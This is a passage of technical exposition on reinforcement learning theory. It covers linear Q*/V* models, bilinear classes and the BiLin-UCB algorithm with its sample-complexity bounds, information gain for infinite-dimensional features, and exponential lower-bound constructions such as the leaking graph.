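The proof uses V = max Q only once, to replace $Q_{h,f}(s_h,a_h)$ by $V_{h,f}(s_h)$, but it fails without this step. In the example, suppose consistency is not required and a candidate has the true action values at step 2 but θ = 0.2 instead of 0.1. With $q_L = 5.5 \cdot 0.2 = 1.1$ and $q_R = 0.2 + 3 \cdot 0.2 = 0.8$, its Bellman errors are all 0 under every policy, so no data could show that it is wrong, yet it values the starting state at 1.1 when the true value is 0.55. The data can be used to check $w_h$ against $\theta_{h+1}$, but only consistency links $\theta_{h+1}$ to $w_{h+1}$. With consistency, a candidate with θ = 0.2 must assign a value of 0.6 to the best action at y, where the reward is 0.3.

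Now let the learner choose, among the candidates that agree with its data so far, the one that predicts the highest value for the starting state. As long as $f^*$ is among them, this prediction is at least $V_1^*(s_1)$, and therefore

$$V_1^*(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_f}(s_1) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathcal{E}_h(f,f) \;\le\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} \big|u_h(f) \cdot x_h(f)\big|.$$

If the policy's value is more than ε below the optimum, its candidate has a Bellman error above ε/H at some step of the episodes the policy generates.

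If the averages were exact, the learner would choose a suboptimal policy in at most dH rounds. A candidate $f$ that has survived the earlier rounds satisfies $u_h(f) \cdot x_h(f_i) = 0$ for every earlier choice $f_i$. If its policy is suboptimal, then $u_h(f) \cdot x_h(f) \neq 0$ at some step $h$, so $x_h(f)$ is not a linear combination of the earlier vectors at that step. This can happen at most d times at each of the H steps. The learner never has to search for a policy that gives a new direction, because every suboptimal optimistic policy gives one.

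### Bilinear classes and Bellman rank

The argument uses little about linear Q* and V* beyond the inner product, and Du and colleagues state it for any problem that has one. Their bilinear class consists of an MDP, a realisable class of candidates, and a discrepancy function $\ell_f$ that the learner can compute from an observed transition $o_h = (r_h, s_h, a_h, s_{h+1})$. There must be maps $W_h$ and $X_h$ from candidates into a Hilbert space such that, for all f, g and h,

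$$|\mathcal{E}_h(f,f)| \le \big|(W_h(f) - W_h(f^*)) \cdot X_h(f)\big|,$$

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\ell_f(o_h,g)]\big| = \big|(W_h(g) - W_h(f^*)) \cdot X_h(f)\big|.$$

In the second condition, $\pi_f$ chooses the actions before step h, and an estimation policy chooses the action at step h. The inequality bounds the loss of an optimistic policy, and the equality lets the learner measure the bound for every candidate from one data set. The maps must exist, but the learner works with $\ell_f$ and does not need to know them.

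For the linear Q*/V* model, the discrepancy is the quantity inside the Bellman error, and the estimation policy is $\pi_f$. We set $W_h(g) = [w_h, \theta_{h+1}]$ and $X_h(f) = x_h(f)$. Both conditions then hold with equality. Other models need a different discrepancy, so the definition does not specify one.

The linear Q*/V* model also fits a narrower notion, low Q-type Bellman rank. The values $\mathcal{E}_h(f,g)$ form a table with one row for each f and one column for each g. If every entry is the inner product of a d-dimensional vector for its row and another for its column, the table has rank at most d, and Du and colleagues say that the problem has Q-type Bellman rank d. The linear Q*/V* model therefore has Q-type Bellman rank at most $d_1 + d_2$. The table's rank can be lower than this bound. In the two-step example, the stacked vectors have six coordinates, but a policy can only go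 left or right at step 1, so the table for that step has at most two distinct rows and rank at most 2.

In the original Bellman rank of Jiang et al., the candidate g determines the action at step h. To test many candidates on shared data, a learner must pick that action at random and use only the episodes in which it matches the candidate's action, so the required sample size grows in proportion to the number of actions. In the Q-type version, $\pi_f$ determines every action, so the sample size does not include this factor.

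### BiLin-UCB line by line

The algorithm, BiLin-UCB, combines the bilinear form with an upper confidence bound, so it acts on the highest value consistent with its data. Its inputs are the number of rounds T, the batch size m and the tolerance R. In each round t from 1 to T, it does the following.

1. Among all candidates g that satisfy $\sum_{i<t} \hat{\mathcal{E}}_h(f_i,g)^2 \le R^2$ at every step h, choose as $f_t$ the one with the largest $V_{1,g}(s_1)$.
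2. Run the greedy policy of $f_t$ for m episodes and record the transitions at each step.

After T rounds the algorithm returns the best of the T policies it has run. The batches already contain good estimates of each policy's value, so picking the best takes no further episodes.

The constraint in line 1 squares the average error of each batch, because averaging the squared errors of single transitions would measure chance as well as error. In the example, the true candidate predicts 0.55 for going left, and the next state is worth 0.8 or 0.3. The error on a single transition is always −0.25 or +0.25, so the average of the squares is 0.0625 in a batch of any size, although the Bellman error is 0. Averaging before squaring removes the noise, but it needs large batches. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) gives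 the same reason for batching in its own method: the expectation sits inside the square, so single samples do not give an unbiased estimate.

The tolerance is $R = \sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon_m$. Since $f^*$ has zero Bellman error under every policy, with high probability its average error on every batch is at most $\varepsilon_m$ in absolute value, and the sum of at most $T$ squared averages is at most $R^2$. When this holds, line 1 never eliminates $f^*$, so the chosen candidate is always optimistic.

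The example shows a complete run. Suppose the batches are large enough to make the averages exact, so that R can be 0, and the learner knows that no value at s can exceed 2.

| Round | Promised value at s | Policy | What the batch fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | right at s, right at y | value 0.3 for right at y, so θ = 0.1 and $q_R = 0.5$ |
| 2 | 2 | left at s, then the best action | $q_L = 0.55$ |
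| 3 | 0.55 | left at s, then the best action | nothing new |

In round 1 many candidates have a predicted value of 2, and in the table we assume that the learner picks one that goes right. As in the previous section, the reward at y determines θ and the value of going left at x. In round 2 only $q_L$ is still unknown, so the optimistic learner goes left. This policy is already optimal, but the learner cannot yet know this because the candidate's predicted value is 2 and the average return is 0.55. In round 3 the predicted value matches the average return.

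### Bounding the rounds when averages are noisy

With finite batches, the surviving candidates need only have small errors on the earlier data, and a vector can be more or less "new". The elliptical potential argument, a standard tool for linear bandits (one-step problems with linear rewards), quantifies this.

Fix a step h, write $x_i$ for $x_h(f_i)$ and $u$ for $u_h(f_t)$, and collect the earlier vectors in the matrix

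$$\Sigma_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} x_i x_i^\top,$$

where λ is a small positive number that makes the matrix invertible. The constraint in line 1 bounds the chosen candidate's errors on the batches. Each batch average is within $\varepsilon_m$ of the true mean, so $\sum_{i<t}(u \cdot x_i)^2 \le 4T\varepsilon_m^2$. If every stacked parameter vector has length at most $B_W$, then u has length at most $2B_W$, and

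$$u^\top \Sigma_t\, u \;\le\; 4\lambda B_W^2 + 4T\varepsilon_m^2.$$

The vectors u that satisfy this inequality fill an ellipsoid. It is thin in directions that the earlier policies have tested and wide in the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the candidate's error on its own new data satisfies

$$(u \cdot x_t)^2 \;\le\; \big(u^\top \Sigma_t\, u\big)\big(x_t^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} x_t\big).$$

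The last factor measures how new the direction $x_t$ is. If it is below 1, the error is small. If it is 1 or more, the determinant of the matrix at least doubles, because

$$\det \Sigma_{t+1} = \det \Sigma_t \cdot \big(1 + x_t^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} x_t\big).$$

The determinant starts at $\lambda^d$ and, if the feature vectors have length at most $B_X$, never exceeds $(\lambda + TB_X^2/d)^d$. It can therefore double at most $d \log_2(1 + TB_X^2/(d\lambda))$ times at each step, and H times as many over all steps. If T is larger than this total, no determinant doubles in at least one round. In that round the candidate's error is small at all H steps at once, as the bound on the policy's loss requires. Du and colleagues average the logarithms of the determinants instead of counting doublings, which gives the same result up to constants.

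The required number of rounds is therefore of order dH times a logarithm. If $TB_X^2/(d\lambda)$ is a billion, the logarithm is about 30. With d = H = 10, as many as 3,000 rounds could then contain a doubling, whereas exact averages would allow at most 100 suboptimal rounds.

The argument can also hold without a finite d, because the logarithm of the determinant can stay small when the vectors $x_i$ extend in only a few directions of an infinite-dimensional space. The next section covers this case.

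### How many episodes this takes

Setting $\lambda = \varepsilon_m^2/B_W^2$ makes each error in the good round at most $2\varepsilon_m\sqrt{T+1}$, so the policy loses at most $2H\varepsilon_m\sqrt{T+1}$. With T of order dH and $\varepsilon_m$ of order $H\sqrt{d/m}$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is about

$$H \cdot \sqrt{dH} \cdot H\sqrt{d/m} \;=\; \frac{d\,H^{5/2}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

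For a loss of at most ε, the batch size m has to be about $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$. Multiplying by dH rounds gives the total:

$$\text{number of episodes} \;\approx\; \frac{d^3 H^6}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Du and colleagues prove this rate for the linear Q*/V* model. Their full bound multiplies it by a constant, by $\ln(1/\delta)$, where δ is the permitted probability of failure, and by the fifth power of a logarithm of d, H, $B_X$, $B_W$ and 1/ε. The bound does not include the number of states or the number of actions, both of which may be infinite.

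The bound shows how the required number of episodes grows, but it doesn't predict how many a real problem would take. The explicit constants in the proof multiply to about two billion, before including logarithmic factors. The powers of d and H are probably higher than necessary too. One factor of d comes from keeping the averages accurate for all candidates at once, and another comes from the number of rounds. The third comes from the tolerance R, which must allow for the combined noise of all T batches, so a candidate can survive even if all its error is in a single batch.

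Tabular problems are a special case of the linear Q*/V* model, with d = SA + S, which is at most 2SA. Zhang and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for tabular problems, so no algorithm can learn all linear Q*/V* models with fewer than about $dH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. BiLin-UCB's guarantee is larger than this lower bound by a factor of $d^2H^3$.

### A faster rate under a stronger assumption

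Chen and colleagues list a better rate for the linear Q*/V* model, $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$, for an algorithm they call OPERA (optimization-based exploration with approximation). The improvement is smaller than a direct comparison with $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ suggests, because the two papers scale rewards differently. Du and colleagues allow an expected reward of up to 1 at each step, so values can reach H, while Chen and colleagues assume that the total reward of an episode is at most 1. Converting from the first scale to the second divides all rewards by H, and therefore ε too. BiLin-UCB's rate then becomes $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$, which is also how Chen and colleagues list it.

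The following table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column uses the scale on which the total reward is at most 1.

| Guarantee | Reward up to 1 per step | Total reward up to 1 | d = H = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLin-UCB | $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^9$ |
| OPERA | $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^6$ |
| Floor from the tabular case | $dH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $dH/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^4$ |

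OPERA's advantage is thus a factor of $dH^2$, or 1,000 in this case. Comparing the printed formulas without converting them would have given 100,000.

The gain comes from avoiding batches, since OPERA runs each policy for a single episode and then updates. Because it works with single transitions, it has to square individual errors, and it removes the noise this adds by subtraction. For a candidate with parameters $w_h$ and $\theta_{h+1}$, it uses $r_h + \theta_{h+1} \cdot \psi(s_{h+1})$ as a label, adds up the squared errors of $w_h \cdot \phi(s_h,a_h)$ against these labels, and subtracts the squared errors of the best fit to the same labels within a comparison class of functions. OPERA keeps the candidate if the difference is below a threshold. In the example, the true candidate's squared error of 0.0625 per transition appears in both sums and cancels almost entirely.

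The subtraction works only if the comparison class contains the average label as a function of state and action. Chen and colleagues call the corresponding condition decomposability and note that it implies a generalised form of completeness, the assumption that a Bellman update of a candidate stays within the class. Linearity of Q* and V* does not provide this. In a linear Q*/V* model the average label is

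$$w_h^* \cdot \phi(s,a) + (\theta_{h+1} - \theta_{h+1}^*) \cdot \mathbb{E}[\psi(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h = s,\ a_h = a].$$

The second term vanishes for the true $\theta_{h+1}^*$, so the label is linear in φ. For any other candidate, the second term contains the expected next features, which can be an arbitrary function of s and a.

Bellman completeness fails in the example if a single feature, equal to 0.55 for left and 0.5 for right, replaces the two action indicators at s. Q* at s is still linear, with weight 1. (The starting state never occurs at step 2, so its rewards there can be set to 0 to keep the model linear at that step too.) A candidate with θ = 0.12 produces average labels of 5.5 · 0.12 = 0.66 for left and 0.2 + 3 · 0.12 = 0.56 for right. A multiple of the feature that equals 0.66 for left equals 0.6 for right, so no linear function fits both labels. Du and colleagues also place the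 linear Q*/V* model outside the Bellman-complete framework.

A learner could enlarge the comparison class until it contained all the average labels, but it would have to know what the expected next features look like. A larger class also raises OPERA's threshold, and so the number of episodes it needs. The rate $d^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ is therefore best read as a guarantee for linear Q*/V* models that also satisfy a completeness condition. Without that condition, the proof above gives $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ on the same scale.

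Chen and colleagues also list a sample complexity of $d^3H^3/\varepsilon^2$ for a framework from *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), one factor of H lower than BiLin-UCB's. The 2021 paper includes the linear Q*/V* model among its examples and gives the difficulty of estimating a linear Q* over all steps as order dH.

### Regret and the number of policy changes

All these rates count the episodes needed to find one good policy. When the reward collected during learning matters, the goal is low regret over K episodes. Completeness matters for regret too. Under decomposability, Chen and colleagues prove a bound on OPERA's regret that grows as $\sqrt{K}$.

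In 2022, the known regret bounds without completeness had worse exponents. Foster and colleagues obtained regret of order $K^{3/4}$ for bilinear classes whose estimation policy is $\pi_f$ itself, as in the linear Q*/V* model. With completeness, their bound improves to $K^{2/3}$. Their method chooses policies by weighing the reward each may lose against the information it brings. They wrote that no algorithm at the time achieved $\sqrt{K}$ regret for general bilinear classes without additional assumptions.

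A simple use of BiLin-UCB already gives a better regret bound than $K^{3/4}$. A learner that knows K can run the algorithm until it finds an ε-optimal policy, then play that policy for the remaining episodes. Because the total reward is at most 1 per episode, the search adds at most about $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$ to the regret, and the remaining episodes add at most εK. Choosing $\varepsilon = (d^3H^4/K)^{1/3}$ makes these two terms equal and gives regret of order $d\,H^{4/3}K^{2/3}$. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods already gave regret bounds for bilinear classes, and present their result as an extension of their framework to learning with value functions.

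Regret of order $\sqrt{K}$ seems achievable. Du and colleagues conjectured that techniques from Kefan Dong and co-authors' work on problems of low Bellman rank would yield regret bounds without completeness. *Maximize to Explore* (2023) gives a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$ for Q-type bilinear classes. This bound would settle the question for the linear Q*/V* model if its proof does not rely on a completeness condition, since the model does not guarantee one.

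Changing the policy can be burdensome, for instance when each new policy has to be deployed on hardware or to the users of a recommender system. BiLin-UCB changes policy only once per batch, so it runs about dH policies in total, up to a logarithmic factor. OPERA may change its policy after every episode. Xiong and colleagues show that an algorithm that can change policy after any episode needs only a few changes. Their learner keeps its current candidate until the candidate's excess squared error on the accumulated data reaches five times the threshold that a new candidate has to meet. The regret still grows as $\sqrt{K}$ up to logarithms, and the number of changes is at most of order $dH\log K$. The theorem assumes decomposability, as OPERA's does.

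Xiong and colleagues tested the idea in a 2,000-episode simulation of a different model, whose transition probabilities are an unknown mixture of known ones. OPERA recomputed its policy 2,000 times, and the new algorithm did so 92.8 times on average over ten runs. The new algorithm cut the average running time from 321.6 to 15.9 seconds, but its regret was slightly higher. They also consider a learner that must schedule its policy changes in advance by dividing the K episodes into B equal batches. Apart from factors of H and logarithms, its regret is of order $d\sqrt{K} + dK/B$ for a linear MDP with d features, so about $\sqrt{K}$ batches are enough to keep the $\sqrt{K}$ rate.

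## Features in infinite-dimensional spaces

In BiLin-UCB's guarantee, the number of rounds and the batch size both depend on the dimension d, so both bounds become infinite when φ and ψ have infinitely many coordinates. Such features can still be useful because guarantees in reinforcement learning can degrade badly when the features fit only approximately. Du and colleagues point out that a richer feature space may avoid this approximation error entirely. Their analysis replaces d with a quantity that depends on how the feature vectors are spread out, regardless of how many coordinates they have.

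### Maximum and critical information gain

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a bounded set of vectors in a Hilbert space and let λ be a positive number. The maximum information gain of n vectors is

$$\gamma_n(\lambda;\mathcal{X}) = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_n \in \mathcal{X}} \ln\det\Big(I + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top\Big).$$

The determinant is well defined even in infinite dimension, because the sum has at most n nonzero eigenvalues. It equals the determinant of $I + K/\lambda$, where K is the n × n matrix of inner products $x_i \cdot x_j$, as Huang, Kakade and colleagues (2021) note in *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension*.

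The name comes from statistics. Suppose a random linear function is Gaussian, its values at x and x′ have covariance x·x′, and someone measures it at $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with Gaussian noise of variance λ. Half the log-determinant is then the mutual information between the measurements and the function, the amount by which the measurements reduce uncertainty about the function. Du and colleagues omit the factor of one half.

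By the determinant identity of the previous section, each vector $x_t$ adds $\ln(1 + x_t^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} x_t)$ to the gain, where $\Sigma_t$ is λI plus the sum of $x_s x_s^\top$ over the earlier vectors. A vector adds more if it points in a new direction than if it repeats an earlier one. For example, n copies of one unit vector have a gain of ln(1 + n/λ), while n orthogonal unit vectors have a gain of n ln(1 + 1/λ).

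The critical information gain $\tilde\gamma(\lambda;\mathcal{X})$ is the smallest positive integer k with $k \ge \gamma_k(\lambda;\mathcal{X})$. For this k, any k vectors each add at most 1 to the information gain on average, so at least one round t has $x_t^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} x_t \le e - 1$, or about 1.7, as the elliptical potential argument requires. To get a round where this bound holds at all H steps, Du and colleagues sum the gains over the H steps before comparing the total with k.

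In d dimensions both quantities are of order d, up to logarithms. If the vectors have length at most $B_X$, the previous section's bound on the determinant gives

$$\gamma_n(\lambda;\mathcal{X}) \le d\,\ln\Big(1 + \frac{nB_X^2}{d\lambda}\Big), \qquad \tilde\gamma(\lambda;\mathcal{X}) \le \Big\lceil 3d\,\ln\Big(1 + \frac{3B_X^2}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\rceil.$$

Conversely, if the set contains d orthogonal unit vectors, any k ≤ d of them have a gain of k ln(1 + 1/λ). This exceeds k when λ is below 1/(e − 1), about 0.58, so the critical gain is larger than d. The critical gain can be far smaller than d when the vectors in the set lie close to a few directions.

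### An easy infinite set and a hard finite one

Let $e_i$ be the vector with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, and take the infinitely many vectors $2^{-i}e_i$ for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a list of n vectors contains the i-th one $n_i$ times, its gain is

$$\sum_{i} \ln\Big(1 + \frac{n_i\,4^{-i}}{\lambda}\Big).$$

About $\log_4(n/\lambda)$ directions have $4^i$ below n/λ, and each contributes at most ln(1 + n/λ) to the gain. All the other directions together contribute at most 4/3. The gain therefore grows no faster than the square of ln(n/λ), even though the vectors span infinitely many dimensions.

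The critical gain for the unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_N$ exceeds N when λ is below 0.58, by the calculation for orthogonal vectors. The table below gives critical gains for both kinds of set.

| Feature vectors | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-i}e_i$ for all i | 22 | 84 |
| $e_1, \dots, e_{10}$ | 92 | 167 |
| $e_1, \dots, e_N$ with N = 1 million | 9.1 million | 16.6 million |

By this measure the infinite-dimensional set is easier than ten unit vectors.

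### The guarantee and its two gains

For the linear Q*/V* model, the relevant vectors are the stacked ones. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all $[\phi(s,a), \psi(s')]$, for every state s, action a and state s′. Let $\mathcal{X}_h$ be the set of average stacked vectors $x_h(f)$ that the candidates' greedy policies produce at step h, and let $\mathcal{X}$ stand for the collection of these sets over all steps. For batches of m episodes, define

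$$G_m = \tilde\gamma\Big(\frac{1}{8B_W^2 m};\,\mathcal{Z}\Big)\cdot \nu_m, \qquad T_m = \tilde\gamma\Big(\frac{144H^2 G_m}{B_W^2 m};\,\mathcal{X}\Big),$$

where $\nu_m$ is a logarithmic factor and $B_W$ bounds the length of the parameter pairs. Corollary 5.3 of Du and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, BiLin-UCB returns after $T_m$ rounds a policy whose value is below the optimum by at most

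$$72\,H^2\,\sqrt{\frac{T_m\,G_m\,\ln(T_m H/\delta)}{m}}.$$

$G_m$ determines how well a batch generalises. With high probability, the batch's averages are accurate for every candidate to within order $H\sqrt{G_m/m}$. $T_m$ is the number of rounds. In $d$ dimensions, $G_m$ is of order $d$ and $T_m$ is of order $dH$, so the loss is about $dH^{5/2}/\sqrt{m}$, as in the previous section.

The gain for $\mathcal{X}_h$ is never larger than the gain for $\mathcal{Z}$. If all but one of the vectors in a list are fixed, the gain increases with a convex function of the remaining vector, so an average of several vectors cannot give a larger gain than the best of them, and it can give a much smaller one. In the two-step example, $\mathcal{X}_1$ has at most two directions, one for each first action.

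A larger batch also makes λ smaller, which raises the critical gain, so the bound on the loss shrinks only if $T_m G_m$ grows more slowly than m. This holds for stacked vectors like $2^{-i}e_i$ because both gains grow only like powers of ln m, so the number of episodes still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithms. For these vectors, with $B_W = 1$ and a batch of 125,000 episodes, the λ in $G_m$ is one millionth and the critical gain is 84.

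### Covering infinitely many candidates

For a finite list of N candidates, a standard concentration bound shows that all batch averages are accurate to within order $H\sqrt{\ln N/m}$. The bound can be applied to an infinite class through a finite cover, which is a finite list such that every candidate in the class makes nearly the same predictions as some member of the list. In d dimensions, the logarithm of the size of such a list is of order d. In infinite dimension, no finite list has a member close to each parameter vector in a ball, because the vectors $e_1, e_2, \dots$ all lie at distance √2 from one another.

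However, two candidates can be far apart as vectors and still give the same values on all the features that occur. Du and colleagues use this to build a cover in three steps.

1. Pick vectors from $\mathcal{Z}$ one at a time, always taking the one with the largest $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$, where Σ is λI plus the sum over the earlier picks. When the number of picks T reaches the critical gain, this largest value has fallen to e − 1 or less, so every vector in $\mathcal{Z}$ satisfies the same bound.
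2. Project each parameter vector w onto the space that the picks span, which has at most about T dimensions, and cover the ball of radius $B_W$ there with a fine grid.
3. Replace w by the grid point w′ nearest to its projection. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|(w-w')\cdot x|^2$ is at most $(e-1)\,(w-w')^\top\Sigma\,(w-w')$ for every x in $\mathcal{Z}$.

The grid ensures that w and w′ give nearly the same predictions on all the picks. The part of w that the projection discards doesn't affect the picks, so it adds only a λ term, at most $4\lambda B_W^2$, to the bound. With $\lambda = \varepsilon^2/(8B_W^2)$ and a fine enough grid, the predictions of w and w′ differ by at most about 1.3ε on every feature vector. The logarithm of the number of grid points is at most of order T, up to a logarithmic factor. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{m}$ gives the λ in the definition of $G_m$.

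*Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) builds a similar cover from a different measure, the eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each input is new, meaning that two candidate functions can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs and still differ clearly on this one. Unlike information gain, the eluder dimension also applies to nonlinear function classes. For linear functions with bounded parameters, Huang and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of a set of feature vectors equals its critical gain up to constants and a logarithm, provided λ matches the accuracy.

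### Kernels

Infinite-dimensional features usually come from a kernel, a formula that gives the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors directly. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel $\exp(-r^2/2\ell^2)$, where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length scale. In *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020) bound the information gain using the rate at which the kernel's eigenvalues fall. The eigenvalues are the features' weights when the kernel is written as a weighted sum over features of comparable size. They keep the D features with the largest weights, which contribute at most order D ln n, and bound the contribution of the rest by n times the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. They then choose D to balance the two parts.

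If the eigenvalues fall exponentially in i, the gain is of order $(\ln n)^2$, the same growth as for the vectors $2^{-i}e_i$. For the squared-exponential kernel on inputs with p coordinates, it is of order $(\ln n)^{p+1}$. If the eigenvalues fall only like $i^{-\beta}$, the bound is about $n^{1/\beta}$. For example, Matérn kernels have β = 1 + 2ν/p, where ν is a parameter for the smoothness of the functions. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) derives bounds for several other kernels, including the rational-quadratic and piecewise-polynomial kernels.

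These rates hold for a fixed λ, but BiLin-UCB shrinks λ as the batches grow, which matters a great deal when the eigenvalues fall slowly. The bound of Vakili and colleagues depends on n/λ and puts the critical gain at about $(1/\lambda)^{1/(\beta-1)}$. For β = 3, with H fixed and logarithms ignored, $G_m$ is then about $m^{1/2}$ and $T_m$ about $m^{1/4}$. The bound on the loss falls only as $m^{-1/8}$, and reaching a loss of ε takes about $\varepsilon^{-10}$ episodes instead of $\varepsilon^{-2}$. For β ≤ 2 the bound does not fall, so with a Matérn kernel the guarantee is useful only if ν > p/2.

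### A small norm is not enough

Some simpler problems don't require information gain if the parameter vector is short. Du and colleagues cite contextual bandits, one-step problems where the learner sees a new state in each round. Regression can predict well in any dimension if the true parameter is short, and a learner that picks among A actions at random tries each one in about 1/A of the rounds. Acting at random no longer works over many steps, as in the combination lock.

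Du and colleagues use the binary tree to show that a short parameter vector is not enough for sample-efficient learning over many steps. The tree has $2^H - 1$ states, and the only nonzero reward is 1, given for one action at one state in the last level. Each state-action pair has its own unit vector as its feature. At each level, Q* is 1 for the pair on the path to the reward and 0 for all others, so its parameter is that pair's unit vector. All features and parameters have length 1, yet any algorithm needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes to come within 0.5 of the optimum with probability 0.9. They state the result for linear MDPs and Bellman-complete classes, which are defined in a later section.

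The argument carries over to the linear Q*/V* model if each state s has its own unit vector ψ(s). At each level, V* is 1 at the state on the path and 0 elsewhere, so θ* is also a unit vector. Each state occurs only at the step that matches its level. At other steps, its rewards can be set to 0 and its transitions can lead to a state without rewards, which keeps both functions linear. The stacked features and the true parameter pairs have length √2 for every H. Consistency does not help the learner, because in the tabular case every w has a matching θ. The features are the same wherever the reward is, so the learner still has to search the leaves. Corollary 5.3 does not contradict this, since the tree has $2^{H+1} - 2$ orthogonal vectors φ(s,a) and the critical gain of the stacked features is at least $2^{H+1} - 2$ when λ is below 0.58.

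### The price of a rich ψ

Stacking two feature vectors adds their inner products, which gives simple bounds on the gain of $\mathcal{Z}$. Writing Φ and Ψ for the sets of all vectors φ(s,a) and ψ(s),

$$\gamma_n(\lambda;\Psi) \;\le\; \gamma_n(\lambda;\mathcal{Z}) \;\le\; \gamma_n(\lambda;\Phi) + \gamma_n(\lambda;\Psi).$$

The upper bound holds because the determinant of a positive definite matrix is at most the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks. *Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (2023) cites a related theorem by Krause and Ong for sums of kernels.

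A richer ψ makes it easier for V* to be linear, but it also raises the information gain. In the extreme case, ψ maps each of N states to its own standard basis vector, which makes every V* linear and raises the critical gain above N.

Shortening the vectors does not solve this problem. Suppose the i-th state has the feature $2^{-i}e_i$. Every V* on the N states is still linear, and for a fixed λ the gain is small. But if the last state has value 1, its weight in θ must be $2^N$, so $B_W$ is at least $2^N$ and the λ in $G_m$ is at most $4^{-N}/(8m)$. At that λ, each of the N directions contributes more than 1 to the gain, so the critical gain again exceeds N. An infinite-dimensional ψ therefore keeps the critical gain small only if V* puts little weight on the short features, and choosing such a ψ requires knowing enough about V*.

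## When only one of the two functions is linear

BiLin-UCB's proof requires both Q* and V* to be linear. If only Q* is linear, some problems take exponentially many samples. The known guarantee for linear V* alone is polynomial only when the number of actions is fixed.

### Linear Q*: one good action among exponentially many

The lower bound for linear Q* comes from *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, which settled an open question in 2020. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner can query a simulator at any state. An algorithm that always comes within 9/128 (about 0.07) of the optimum then needs at least

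$$\min\big(e^{\Omega(d)},\ \Omega(2^H)\big)$$

queries in the worst case, where Ω hides constants. Online learners have less access than this, so the bound applies to them too.

The proof uses a tree of states with about $e^{(d-1)/128}$ actions, one of which, a*, is best at every state. Taking a* yields a reward and leads to states with no further rewards. Any other action leads one level down the tree and yields nothing until the last step, where the reward is 1 with probability at most $\varepsilon = \tfrac13 (2/3)^H$ (about one in two billion for H = 50) and otherwise 0. The learner therefore has to find a* by chance or wait for the very rare reward at the last step.

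Choosing any action other than a* at the first step loses at least 1/4 in value. But the scale of the values falls by a factor of 1.5 with each step, and at the last step no action is worth more than 2ε. The features shrink with the values, which keeps Q* linear with a single parameter vector.

The same paper gives an upper bound. A learner with global access can run regression backwards from the last step, sampling well-chosen state-action pairs at each step. The regression error grows by a factor of up to $2 + \sqrt{2d}$ per step. With $d = 50$ features the factor is 12, so over ten steps an initial error of $10^{-12}$ can grow to 0.06. To come within δ of the optimum, the method needs about $H^5(2d)^{H+1}/\delta^2$ queries, which is practical only for very short episodes.

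The number of actions alone does not make the problem hard. When H = 1, polynomially many samples are enough for any number of actions, because every reward is an unbiased label for regression. The tiny difference between actions at the last step is a more plausible cause. The suboptimality gap is the smallest positive difference in Q* between the best action and another action at the same state. A fixed gap rules out the 2020 construction.

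### The leaking graph

The problems of Wang and colleagues mentioned earlier show that a fixed gap is still not enough for an online learner. Weisz and colleagues observe that the construction replaces tiny values at late steps with a tiny probability of reaching those steps.

The construction starts from unit vectors v(1), …, v(m) in d dimensions that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two of them lies between −γ and γ, with γ = 1/6. At most d vectors can be exactly orthogonal, but by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma there exist $m = \lfloor e^{d/288} \rfloor$ nearly orthogonal ones. For d = 4,000, m is more than a million.

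There are m actions and m + 1 states: a state $\bar a$ for each action a, and a terminal state f. Each episode starts in one of the m ordinary states, all equally likely. One action a* is special, and the learner does not know which, so there are m possible MDPs. For two different actions a and b, let

$$p(a,b) = v(a)\cdot v(b) + \tfrac13,$$

which lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the last step, the rules at an ordinary state $\bar a$ other than $\bar a^*$ are as follows.

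| Action at $\bar a$ | Reward | Next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| a* | p(a,a*) | f | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| a, the state's own label | 1/8 | f | 1/8 |
| any other b | −p(a,b)/3 | $\bar b$ with probability p(a,b), otherwise f | −1/12 to 1/12 |

At the state $\bar a^*$, the special action is also the state's own label, and the second row applies to it. At f, action 1 gives reward 0, every other action gives −1, and the state never changes. The graph "leaks" because every attempted move from one ordinary state to another has probability at least 1/2 of ending in f.

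The feature vectors have d + 1 coordinates:

$$\phi(\bar a, b) = \big(0,\ p(a,b)\,v(b)\big) \text{ for } b \neq a, \qquad \phi(\bar a, a) = \big(\tfrac18,\ 0\big),$$

with φ(f,1) = 0 and φ(f,b) = (−1, 0) for b ≠ 1. They do not depend on a*, so the learner can know them all in advance. The parameter is $w^* = (1, v(a^*))$ at every step, and at step H the reward of each state-action pair is exactly $w^* \cdot \phi$.

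### Q* is linear and the gap is 1/24

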